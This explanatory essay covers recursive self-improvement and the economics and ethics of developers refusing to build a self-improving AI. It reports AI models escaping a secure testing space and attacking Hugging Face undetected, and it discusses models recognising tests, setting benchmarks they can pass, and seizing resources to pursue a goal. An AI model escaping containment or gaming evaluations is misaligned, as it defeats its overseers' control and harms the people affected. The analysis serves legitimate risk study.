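# Why developers might refuse to build a self-improving rival AI, and whether self-improvement can be avoided

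## What is a self-improving AI, and whose rival would it be?

A self-improving AI is a system that helps make itself or its successors more capable. When each improved system helps produce the next improvement, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In the full sense of the term, RSI runs without human direction. No leading developer claimed to have reached that stage by the autumn of 2026.

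Statisticians and computer scientists discussed self-improving AI decades before anyone could try to build it. It is now a practical matter for companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both give AI a growing share of their research work and warn that an AI able to improve itself might escape human control. Whether a developer with that fear could sensibly stop depends first on what exactly it would be refusing to build.

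### The intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke German ciphers alongside the computing pioneer Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave the idea its classic form. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The version that most later writers quote came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument then runs as follows:

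1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the step would repeat. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
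5. After the first such machine people need invent nothing more, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute if we accept the definition. People built the machine, and the machine is better than people at design, so it should be able to design something better than itself. The fourth step, the explosion, assumes much more. The new design might be only slightly better, or might take a very long time to find, and in either case there would be no explosion. Whether AI research gets harder faster than the researchers, human or artificial, get better at it is an empirical question, although Good thought the explosion was certain.

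Good gave an economic reason to build machines that exceed human intelligence. B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer, had remarked that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to produce human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost, which would greatly change the case for investing. His guess of 1978 for the date (Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*) was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

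Later writers set a lower standard than Good, whose machine beats people at everything. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) requires only an AI as skilled as its makers at designing AI systems. Such a system might set off a rapid series of improvements, because it would be improving the same intelligence it uses to make them. By this standard, a developer could build a self-improving AI that is still mediocre at many other tasks.

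Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the condition in the last step. Good expected people to learn how to control an ultraintelligent machine from the machine itself, not to work it out on their own. But they could rely on its instructions only if it were already docile, and they would want the instructions to make it docile. In 1959 Good had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. How to do that is still an open research problem.

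### Three things the phrase can mean

The word "self-improvement" suggests a system that alters itself. In 1962, Good considered letting a machine improve itself in this sense, for example by growing larger, as an alternative to having it design its own replacement. Der Spiegel (2026) describes recursive self-improvement similarly, as algorithms that could one day set their own goals and optimise themselves accordingly. Current language models mostly do not work like this. A model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical values that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. To change them, somebody has to train the model further or train a new one.

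Most current discussion is about AI systems that design a more capable successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says more concretely that the previous version of Claude could build each new one, with no human involvement. "Self" is a loose word here because the older system need not change. The improved AI is a different system, and its goals might differ from those of the system that built it.

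In the weakest sense of self-improvement, AI speeds up the people who design its successor, but those people still decide what to build. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, carried by the Los Angeles Times).

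Developers do not agree on which of these they mean. According to the Los Angeles Times, some count any contribution from AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others reserve the term for AI that does this fully autonomously. OpenAI uses the phrase "full RSI", which implies that there is a partial kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains the company's use of the term as AI helping to develop more AI, with people still setting priorities and assessing results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was unimpressed by the term's popularity and noted that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a long post about its internal use of AI, did not expand the abbreviation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that each Grok model builds the next, then clarified that the process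 was not yet fully automatic.

This confusion makes statements about self-improvement hard to compare. In June, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that it was already beginning across the industry. Three months of progress may explain some of the difference, but most of it seems to come from a change of definition, since the June essay was about full autonomy and Amodei was describing AI's growing part in developing the next generation.

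The meaning of "self-improving AI" also affects how much a developer would give up by refusing to build one. A developer that refused to let AI speed up its staff would have to take away their coding tools, but one that refused only to let AI design a successor on its own could keep the tools and insist that people go on making the main decisions. @IT sets out a scale from AI that assists with development, through AI that automates the research process, to AI that runs the whole improvement loop by itself. Each step leads gradually into the next, and there is no agreed point at which self-improvement starts.

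### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic divides the work of building such a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, while research covers choosing experiments and interpreting their results. AI is now used in nearly every part of this work, though more extensively in some parts than in others.

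Researchers begin by deciding which weakness of the present model to work on and which ideas should get a share of the available computing power. According to Anthropic, people's main remaining advantage for now is their judgement about which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal, Fortune (2026) reports, is an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions. The researcher would differ from the intern largely in being able to choose the direction of the work.

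Engineers then write programs that prepare data, spread the training across many chips and measure the results. AI has progressed furthest at this step, and Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. People set the goal and review the result, but for much of this work they no longer have to supply the method.

Before developers commit to a large training run, they test ideas in smaller experiments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a painstaking routine in which researchers adjust hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a model learns), run thousands of tests, compare outputs and look for ways to get more from the same hardware. Much of this work suits automation because a score shows fairly quickly whether a change has helped. In one trial that Anthropic published in 2026, nine copies of Claude spent five days proposing ideas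 about AI safety, testing them and planning further tests. People had chosen the research question and the scoring method. @IT reasonably declines to call this recursive self-improvement in the full sense, since the copies did not redesign a frontier model or the system that trains one.

In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text and other material, which staff have to collect and filter. Models can now produce some of this material. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which the previous model helps generate training data for the next.

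Pre-training produces a base model, which further training adapts to particular kinds of work. One important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. When an answer is right, training makes the kind of text that led to it more likely. No person has to mark the answers, so this part of training already runs with little human judgement in each round. Salvaggio doubts that it leads much further, because gains on checkable problems need not bring gains in the other abilities a system would need to drive its own improvement, such as noticing that an approach has failed and starting again.

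Training runs also fail and need fixing. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days.

Finally, the developer evaluates the model. Staff test what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously, and managers decide whether to release it. AI helps with evaluation too. Anthropic, for example, has Claude review proposed changes to its code and judge whether coding sessions succeeded. Handing over evaluation is more serious than handing over coding or experiments, because people rely on evaluation to find out whether the rest of the work has gone wrong. If AI chose the research, ran it and judged it, people would learn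 about a bad successor mainly from the system that made it.

### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Developers cannot simply write those goals into a model, so they reward good behaviour in training, and a model may learn the behaviour without acquiring the goal behind it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that has gone wrong, and it can happen without malice. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued in 2014 that staying in operation, gathering resources and becoming more capable are useful steps towards almost any goal. A superintelligent machine whose only aim was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would still have reason to take resources that people need and to treat people as an obstacle. This is a theoretical prediction about systems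 that did not exist at the time, and it assumes a machine that pursues its goal single-mindedly.

Self-improvement adds a worry that does not depend on that assumption. Anthropic reports that today's models are misaligned on rare occasions, and fears that these faults could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also says that models might instead be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, and it does not claim to know which will happen. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

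### A rival AI and a competing developer

A rival AI is a system whose goals conflict with its makers' and which is capable enough to prevail. Its makers would face it first, but it would be everyone else's rival too. A competing developer, by contrast, is another company or state that is working on advanced AI and might build it first. Losing to a competing developer could mean losing customers or military advantage, while losing to a rival AI could mean that no human institution is still in charge, including the developer that won the race.

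Fear of a rival AI gives developers a reason to stop research on self-improving AI, but fear of a competing developer gives them a reason to continue, and the same people often hold both fears. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that if one team built a powerful AI and managed to confine it, other teams would probably be close behind and might be less careful. Anthropic now reasons similarly about itself. It thinks that an effective slowdown would probably be good for the world, but that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A developer that stops alone removes the danger that its own laboratory will produce a rival AI, but another laboratory could still produce one.

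Good took both fears seriously, some decades apart. In 1962 he supposed that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would confer by satellite and decide to merge, which he thought might lead to world government. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced with "extinction". He reasoned that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

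## Why would a developer refuse to build one?

In 1998 Good expected people to keep building such machines despite the danger. The natural reply is that a developer that feared a rival AI would not build one. A commenter on an internet forum argued that people who believe in democracy dislike the idea of an AI as a benevolent dictator, because they doubt it would stay benevolent, and that a real dictator does not want a superhuman rival. The commenter asked who, then, would want to build one.

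Spelled out, the argument from reluctance runs as follows:

1. An AI that can improve itself may escape its makers' direction.
2. If it does, its makers lose whatever they wanted from it, and perhaps their lives.
3. The makers know this.
4. They are free not to build it.
5. So they will not build it.

The argument is appealing because it assumes only that developers care about themselves, not that they care about humanity. But its premises are only about what "may" happen, so they don't establish the conclusion. People drive even though it may kill them, because the danger is small and they want to get somewhere. Developers would have nothing to gain by building the AI if it were certain to escape, but when escape is only possible, their choice depends on how likely it is and how much they stand to win or lose.

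### How much risk is worth taking

Take a single developer, with no competitors, that must decide whether to build a self-improving AI. If the system obeys, the developer gains 1. (The unit doesn't matter, since the calculation only compares gains with losses.) If the system escapes, the developer loses L. If the developer abstains, it gets 0. Call the chance of escape p. The expected value of building is then

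(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L),

which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + L). If failure costs nine times what success would bring, building pays as long as the chance of failure is below 10%. If failure costs 99 times as much, the limit falls to 1%.

So a developer can understand the danger and still build the system. If it puts L at 9 and the chance of failure at 5%, it expects to gain 0.5. Going ahead would then be reasonable by its own estimates, even if it fears the system.

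Abstaining has a value of 0 only if life goes on as before for those who abstain. It does not for a person dying of a disease that an advanced AI might cure, or for a government losing a war. Writers on AI risk have pointed out that people in such a position could rationally release an AI that they thought would probably destroy them. If abstaining has a value of −A, building is the better choice when p is below (1 + A)/(1 + L), and when A is as large as L, any chance of success is enough. A developer that expects a competitor to build the same system anyway is in a similar position, which is why competition changes the choice so much.

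### Who bears the loss

A company can lose only what it has, and its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. That is a lot to lose, but the damage a rival AI could do has no such limit. According to @IT, one danger Amodei describes is a swarm of AI agents that attacks much of the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who owned or depended on the attacked machines.

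Suppose L is 9 for the company and 99 for society, and the chance of failure is 5%. The company expects to gain 0.5 and society expects to lose 4. At any chance of failure between 1% and 10%, the company would want to build and everyone else would have reason to stop it.

This example is unfair to the company because it gives society only the same gain as the company, although the public would share in the benefits too. If society's gain were eleven times as large, the two limits would be the same. In general, the company accepts more risk than society should when its share of the gains is larger than its share of the losses. That may not happen with an ordinary product, because customers can gain far more from it than its maker does. But in a catastrophe that killed most people, the company would bear only a tiny share of the losses, since its staff and shareholders would be a tiny fraction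 of the dead.

Contracts reduce a company's losses a little further. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit most claims under the agreement to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For business users, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set the limit at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. These limits apply only to customers, so a stranger whose business an escaped AI had wrecked could still sue, but could recover no more than the company can pay.

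Self-preservation closes part of the gap between a developer's interests and society's. A chief executive who is already rich gains little from another billion dollars, and he would die too if the AI killed everyone. This is probably the best point in favour of the argument from reluctance, because it doesn't require him to care about anyone but himself. But a self-interested executive would weigh only his own death, not billions of others, and he may want other things from success, such as fame or a cure for ageing.

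Developers do refuse business when the loss would fall mainly on them. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build competing products, including competing AI models. OpenAI forbids individual users in Europe to use its systems' output to develop competing models, and its *Business Terms* contain a similar ban for companies, with an exception. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbid using the service to develop competing models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an independent summary, still listed that restriction in May 2026. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page for customers, describes such restrictions as standard in the industry and explains them partly by the company's investment in safety.

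OpenAI has been willing to lose a large customer over its terms. In August 2026 it told SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had acquired, and proposed ending access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company made this decision because, given its experience with Musk's companies, it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

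But these bans target other companies' products, not rival AI. They don't prevent a developer from using its own model to build a successor, which Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. The bans are good evidence that a developer will turn away money rather than strengthen a company that might beat it, but poor evidence that it would do the same to avoid a danger it shares with everyone else.

### A servant, not a rival

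Hardly anyone sets out to build a rival AI. Developers want a system that does research, writes software and follows instructions, and they expect to get one. The forum commenter found this reassuring and argued that an army gains nothing from a weapon that might attack it of its own accord, so it will keep its weapons under control and do the necessary safety research in its own interest. On this view, people will build limited agents that do particular jobs and have working overrides, and nobody has a reason to build an all-purpose "God AI" that answers to no one.

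But developers can move gradually from one to the other without ever deciding to. Firms that trade shares within fractions of a second cannot ask a person to approve each order, so they let a program decide and keep a kill switch. The commenter found this encouraging, because the overrides had improved as the programs gained autonomy. That is a fair point about trading programs, which do not try to get around the switch. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software might find one in its own controls. A long record of obedience is some evidence of safety, but developers collect it from earlier, weaker systems.

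Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes to the other extreme, arguing that if models are more capable than the people who design and train them, those people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. That doesn't follow, because managers direct people who are cleverer than they are, and ability alone does not give a system goals that conflict with its makers'. Developers therefore have to estimate the risk of losing control.

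There is now some evidence that developers can be wrong about what they have built. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that a handful of OpenAI's models coordinated an escape from a secure testing space and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that their developers did not detect it. Nobody had asked the models to do this. They were not a full rival AI, since OpenAI plainly remained in charge of its laboratory, but they were less obedient than it had expected.

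Nolan reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, but the consequences can be more severe when they don't. In the calculation, the chance of failure falls while the loss rises. Suppose that a developer gains 1 if its present model succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, and that the chance of failure is 8%. The developer expects to gain 0.2. Its next model is half as likely to fail, but a failure would bring three times the loss. If the gain from success stayed the same, the developer would now expect to lose 0.12, even though the new model is more obedient.

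### What the builders believe

The claim that AI's makers know about the danger became harder to doubt in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, Jain quotes his claim that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

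Outsiders cannot check what people told Coxon in private, but two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

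Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had already resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril, and Alexander Turner had left Google DeepMind in June. In NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026), Turner agrees with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet.

These statements embarrass the companies, and two of the people who made them still drew a salary from Anthropic, so it is hard to dismiss them as advertising. They are less useful as a guide to what the typical employee thinks, because Hubinger, Marks, Sharma and Turner all worked on safety, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to choose that work. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, provides a broader sample. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances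 in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference suggests that these estimates depend a good deal on the question's wording.

A developer cannot simply use Hubinger's figure as p, because it covers every developer's systems over ten years and counts only failures that kill everyone. Still, it gives an idea of the stakes. If one system carried a 10% chance of extinction, building it would be worthwhile only if extinction were less than nine times as bad as success would be good. Very few people would accept that condition, and developers who build anyway are probably not comparing the risk with a safe world in which nobody builds.

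Coxon addressed why people who believe this are still building. He said many at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he said, but they are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Marks gave commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons. If they are right about Anthropic, the company is carrying on even though its people understand the danger.

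People disagree about how large the danger is. The National reports that others in Silicon Valley remain enthusiastic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed some of the public's unease on the industry's failure to explain the benefits of AI. This disagreement makes refusal less likely to stop a project. With L at 9, an employee who puts the chance of failure at 15% has a reason to leave, while a colleague who puts it at 5% has a reason to stay. If the first employee resigns, the average estimate of failure within the company falls, even though nobody there has learned anything new about the system.

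A larger group of staff has asked for help instead of resigning. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. The National reports more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. Amodei later wrote, in the essay that @IT describes, that recursive self-improvement calls for extreme caution, including about whether to pursue it at all. This reluctance seems real, though it is mostly about continuing at the present speed, and most of those who express it have stayed in their jobs.

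### People who would welcome a successor

The argument also assumes that developers would count their replacement by AI as a loss, but some people would not. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. These points support the claim that succession will happen, but they don't show that it would be good. To argue for that, Sutton suggests that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve.

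A developer who fully shared this attitude would have an L of about zero, and would build a rival AI at almost any chance of losing control. But the attitude is harder to defend than the prediction. One defence is that the value of a life depends on its intelligence or complexity, so abler beings matter more. Someone who thinks that happiness matters most, or who simply wants their children to live, has no reason to agree. Also, not every rival AI would make a good heir, since one like Muehlhauser and Bostrom's single-minded mathematical machine would leave behind very little to admire.

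Neither Coxon nor Marks mentions a wish for AI successors among the reasons companies carry on, so that wish probably explains little of what the large developers do. It matters more as an exception to the rule that nobody wants a superhuman rival, because the argument from reluctance holds only if everyone who could build such a system refuses.

### Whether refusal can last

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers replies to critics of his argument for an intelligence explosion. He holds that AI far beyond the human level will arrive within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as disinterest or a decision not to create successors. A developer's refusal to build a self-improving AI would be a motivational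 defeater, as would an AI's decision not to improve on itself.

When he first set out the argument, he thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. He thereby conceded a lot to the argument from reluctance. But he found it far from obvious that there would be any such defeaters, and he doubted that people could indefinitely keep such systems from being developed.

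Suppose developers are so cautious that the chance of any of them building such an AI is only 1% in a given year. Over a century, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A refusal that works for ten years may be very valuable, but on the timescale Chalmers has in mind it is only a delay. He thinks it is "probably inevitable" that someone will produce an unconfined AI of greater than human intelligence, and that it had better be benign.

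Chalmers applies similar reasoning to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from making further AI of that kind until people understood the risks. He replies that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent system that it could not restrain.

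Martin finds much the same outlook in the AI industry and calls it "collective fatalism", the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will invent it sooner or later. This casts doubt on the claim that developers are free not to build, but doesn't refute it. Any one developer can still stop, and even if someone will eventually build the system, it doesn't follow that a particular company has to build it now. A few extra years could help a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to control the system. Fatalism is also partly self-fulfilling, since every developer that believes the others will continue has one more reason to do the same.

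Coxon accepts that the race is real but doesn't think it justifies taking part. In his resignation post, quoted by Financial Express, he argued that a private company should not launch such a gamble on its own, and that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By that standard, a developer would have to show that it had looked seriously for ways to slow down together with other developers before claiming it had no choice but to build.

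## What does a developer gain by letting AI build AI?

Coxon was addressing companies that say a race leaves them no choice, but even a developer with no competitors would have reasons to let AI build AI. It could get more research out of the same staff and chips, and it might learn sooner how to make its models safe. The earlier calculation of acceptable risk set the gain from success at 1, but a developer that expects a larger gain will accept a higher chance of failure.

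### Staff, chips and quick answers

Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Anthropic told prospective investors that it must divide limited funds between staff, computing power and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Investors also pay a great deal for such people. Mirendil, a start-up whose two founders had left Anthropic after barely a year, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). The investors were probably paying mostly for the founders and their plan.

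A developer doesn't have to recruit a model, and can run many copies of it at once. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI work a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. The work costs OpenAI less than that to produce, but the company evidently values the help highly, since it could have sold some of that scarce computing power to customers instead.

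Savings on chips could matter even more than savings on staff. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing power in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If AI had found a way to do the same work with 10% less computing, Anthropic would have saved about $730 million that year. More likely, it would have used the freed computing power to train a better model, which might then have found the next saving. If each round let the same chips do 10% more work, seven rounds would nearly double what they could do. Later savings are probably harder to find than early ones, so a developer can't count on this pace.

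AI can also help design the chips. Two former Google researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate that work. The company says Google used the founders' earlier system, AlphaChip, in four generations of its AI chips. Exame's *Startup de chips de IA é avaliada em US$ 4 bi* (2026) reports that Ricursive raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion two months after its launch.

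AI research is easier to automate than most research because much of it gives quick results. A drug company can use AI to design a molecule, but then has to wait for results from patients. Staff at OpenAI report that AI agents are especially good at finding faults in the systems that run researchers' experiments. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

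The investor GV goes further in *Recursive Superintelligence*, which explains why it invested in a start-up of that name. GV argues that because "AI is code, and now AI can code", AI can close the loop of self-improvement. This skips a step, because it is much easier to check that a program runs than to check that it was worth writing. GV expects the start-up's system to write its own benchmarks, the tests researchers use to measure progress, and a system that sets its own tests may set ones it can pass. Thickstun told the Associated Press that earlier attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps, because Anthropic's figures show AI doing more and more of the research. He also called this probably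 the worst idea in human history, the Los Angeles Times reports.

### Help with safety

The same tools can do safety research, which gives cautious staff a reason to want them. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and hopes that more capable systems will help defend against dangerous AI agents. Someone who doubts that people can solve alignment in time without AI's help could reasonably both want and fear such a system.

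Whether faster safety research makes anyone safer depends on how much AI also speeds up the work of building more capable systems. Suppose a developer is eight years away from building a dangerous system and ten years away from knowing how to control it. If AI doubles the pace of both kinds of research, the developer could build the system in four years and control it in five. The dangerous gap shrinks from two years to one but doesn't close. To close it, AI would have to speed up safety research by at least a quarter more than it speeds up the rest, or the developer would have to move staff and computing power to safety.

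In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to company figures reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety therefore had a larger share of AI-driven research than of the company's other research, but most of the computing power for AI-driven research still went elsewhere.

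Safety research is also harder to automate, because its results are harder to check. Developers can measure whether a program runs faster, but a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test. Anthropic told investors that this possibility significantly limits its ability to assess its models. It also warned that self-improving models could pass on faults that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anyone who leaves alignment research to AI runs into the problem with Good's last condition, which is that they have to trust the system before they know how to make it trustworthy. People can check the AI's work, but checking uses up some of the time the AI has saved.

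### Goals, start-ups and curiosity

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would have its AI research intern ready by September 2026 and its automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal on time. It says the second could make advanced AI cheap enough to benefit people worldwide, but that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

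Other developers differ in how much autonomy they want to give AI. In March 2026, Musk expected the Grok models' improvement to be fully automated by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said he wants very capable AI that works within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. If that is possible, a developer could get many of the gains without a closed loop, in which AI chooses, runs and judges the research.

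Outsiders know about these programmes mainly from what the companies publish. Perrigo (2026), in TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described an October 2026 report as a rare look at the efforts of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some start-ups exist mainly to automate research, starting with AI research. Jeff Dean, long one of Google's best-known engineers, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. In early December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its founding team had 43 people. Recursive Superintelligence, the company GV backed, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Together with Mirendil and Ricursive, these companies raised $2.35 billion, and all four were very young when they did.

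Recursive first wants to build a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" and use it for AI research. Medicine, batteries and fusion power would come later. This order makes sense because a better research tool speeds up all later research. But the same reasoning applies to each improved tool, so the company can't use it to decide when to stop improving the tool and start on the other fields.

Academic researchers are interested too, although many of them own no shares in AI companies. Foom, an online magazine, reported that organisers expected more than 500 people at a workshop on recursive self-improvement planned for a leading AI conference in April 2026. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the research "unconscionable" and complained that people were treating it like an arcane mathematical puzzle. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could have emphasised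 safety more, but said that the field was at an early stage and that safety research would be very welcome.

### Anthropic's flotation

The sums at Anthropic are far larger. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a public sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of this went to the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Private sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others brought in another $26 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

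The founders also gained personally. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares, which would have brought them about $1.9 billion at the offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts each of the seven founders' fortunes at over $20 billion, though they have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity.

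Investors were paying for Anthropic's future models as much as for its present ones. Anthropic told them that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a continuous series of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". After a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan.

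Anthropic has also committed some $900 billion to computing power and data centres, which it can pay only if it grows. That is about eleven years of revenue at the rate of $81 billion a year it was earning at the end of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud computing contracts. It would have to pay for them even if it delayed its next model.

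### The price of a six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. To see what such a delay might cost, take a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year, which was Anthropic's longer-term trend according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If its revenue is now R, then in t years it will be R × 10^t. A delay that shifts the whole curve by six weeks, or 6/52 of a year, changes this to

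R × 10^(t − 6/52) ≈ 0.77 × R × 10^t.

At any later date, revenue is about 23% lower than it would have been.

The delay costs less if revenue grows more slowly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by about 4.7, and the same delay would then cost 16%. If revenue only doubled each year, the delay would cost about 8%.

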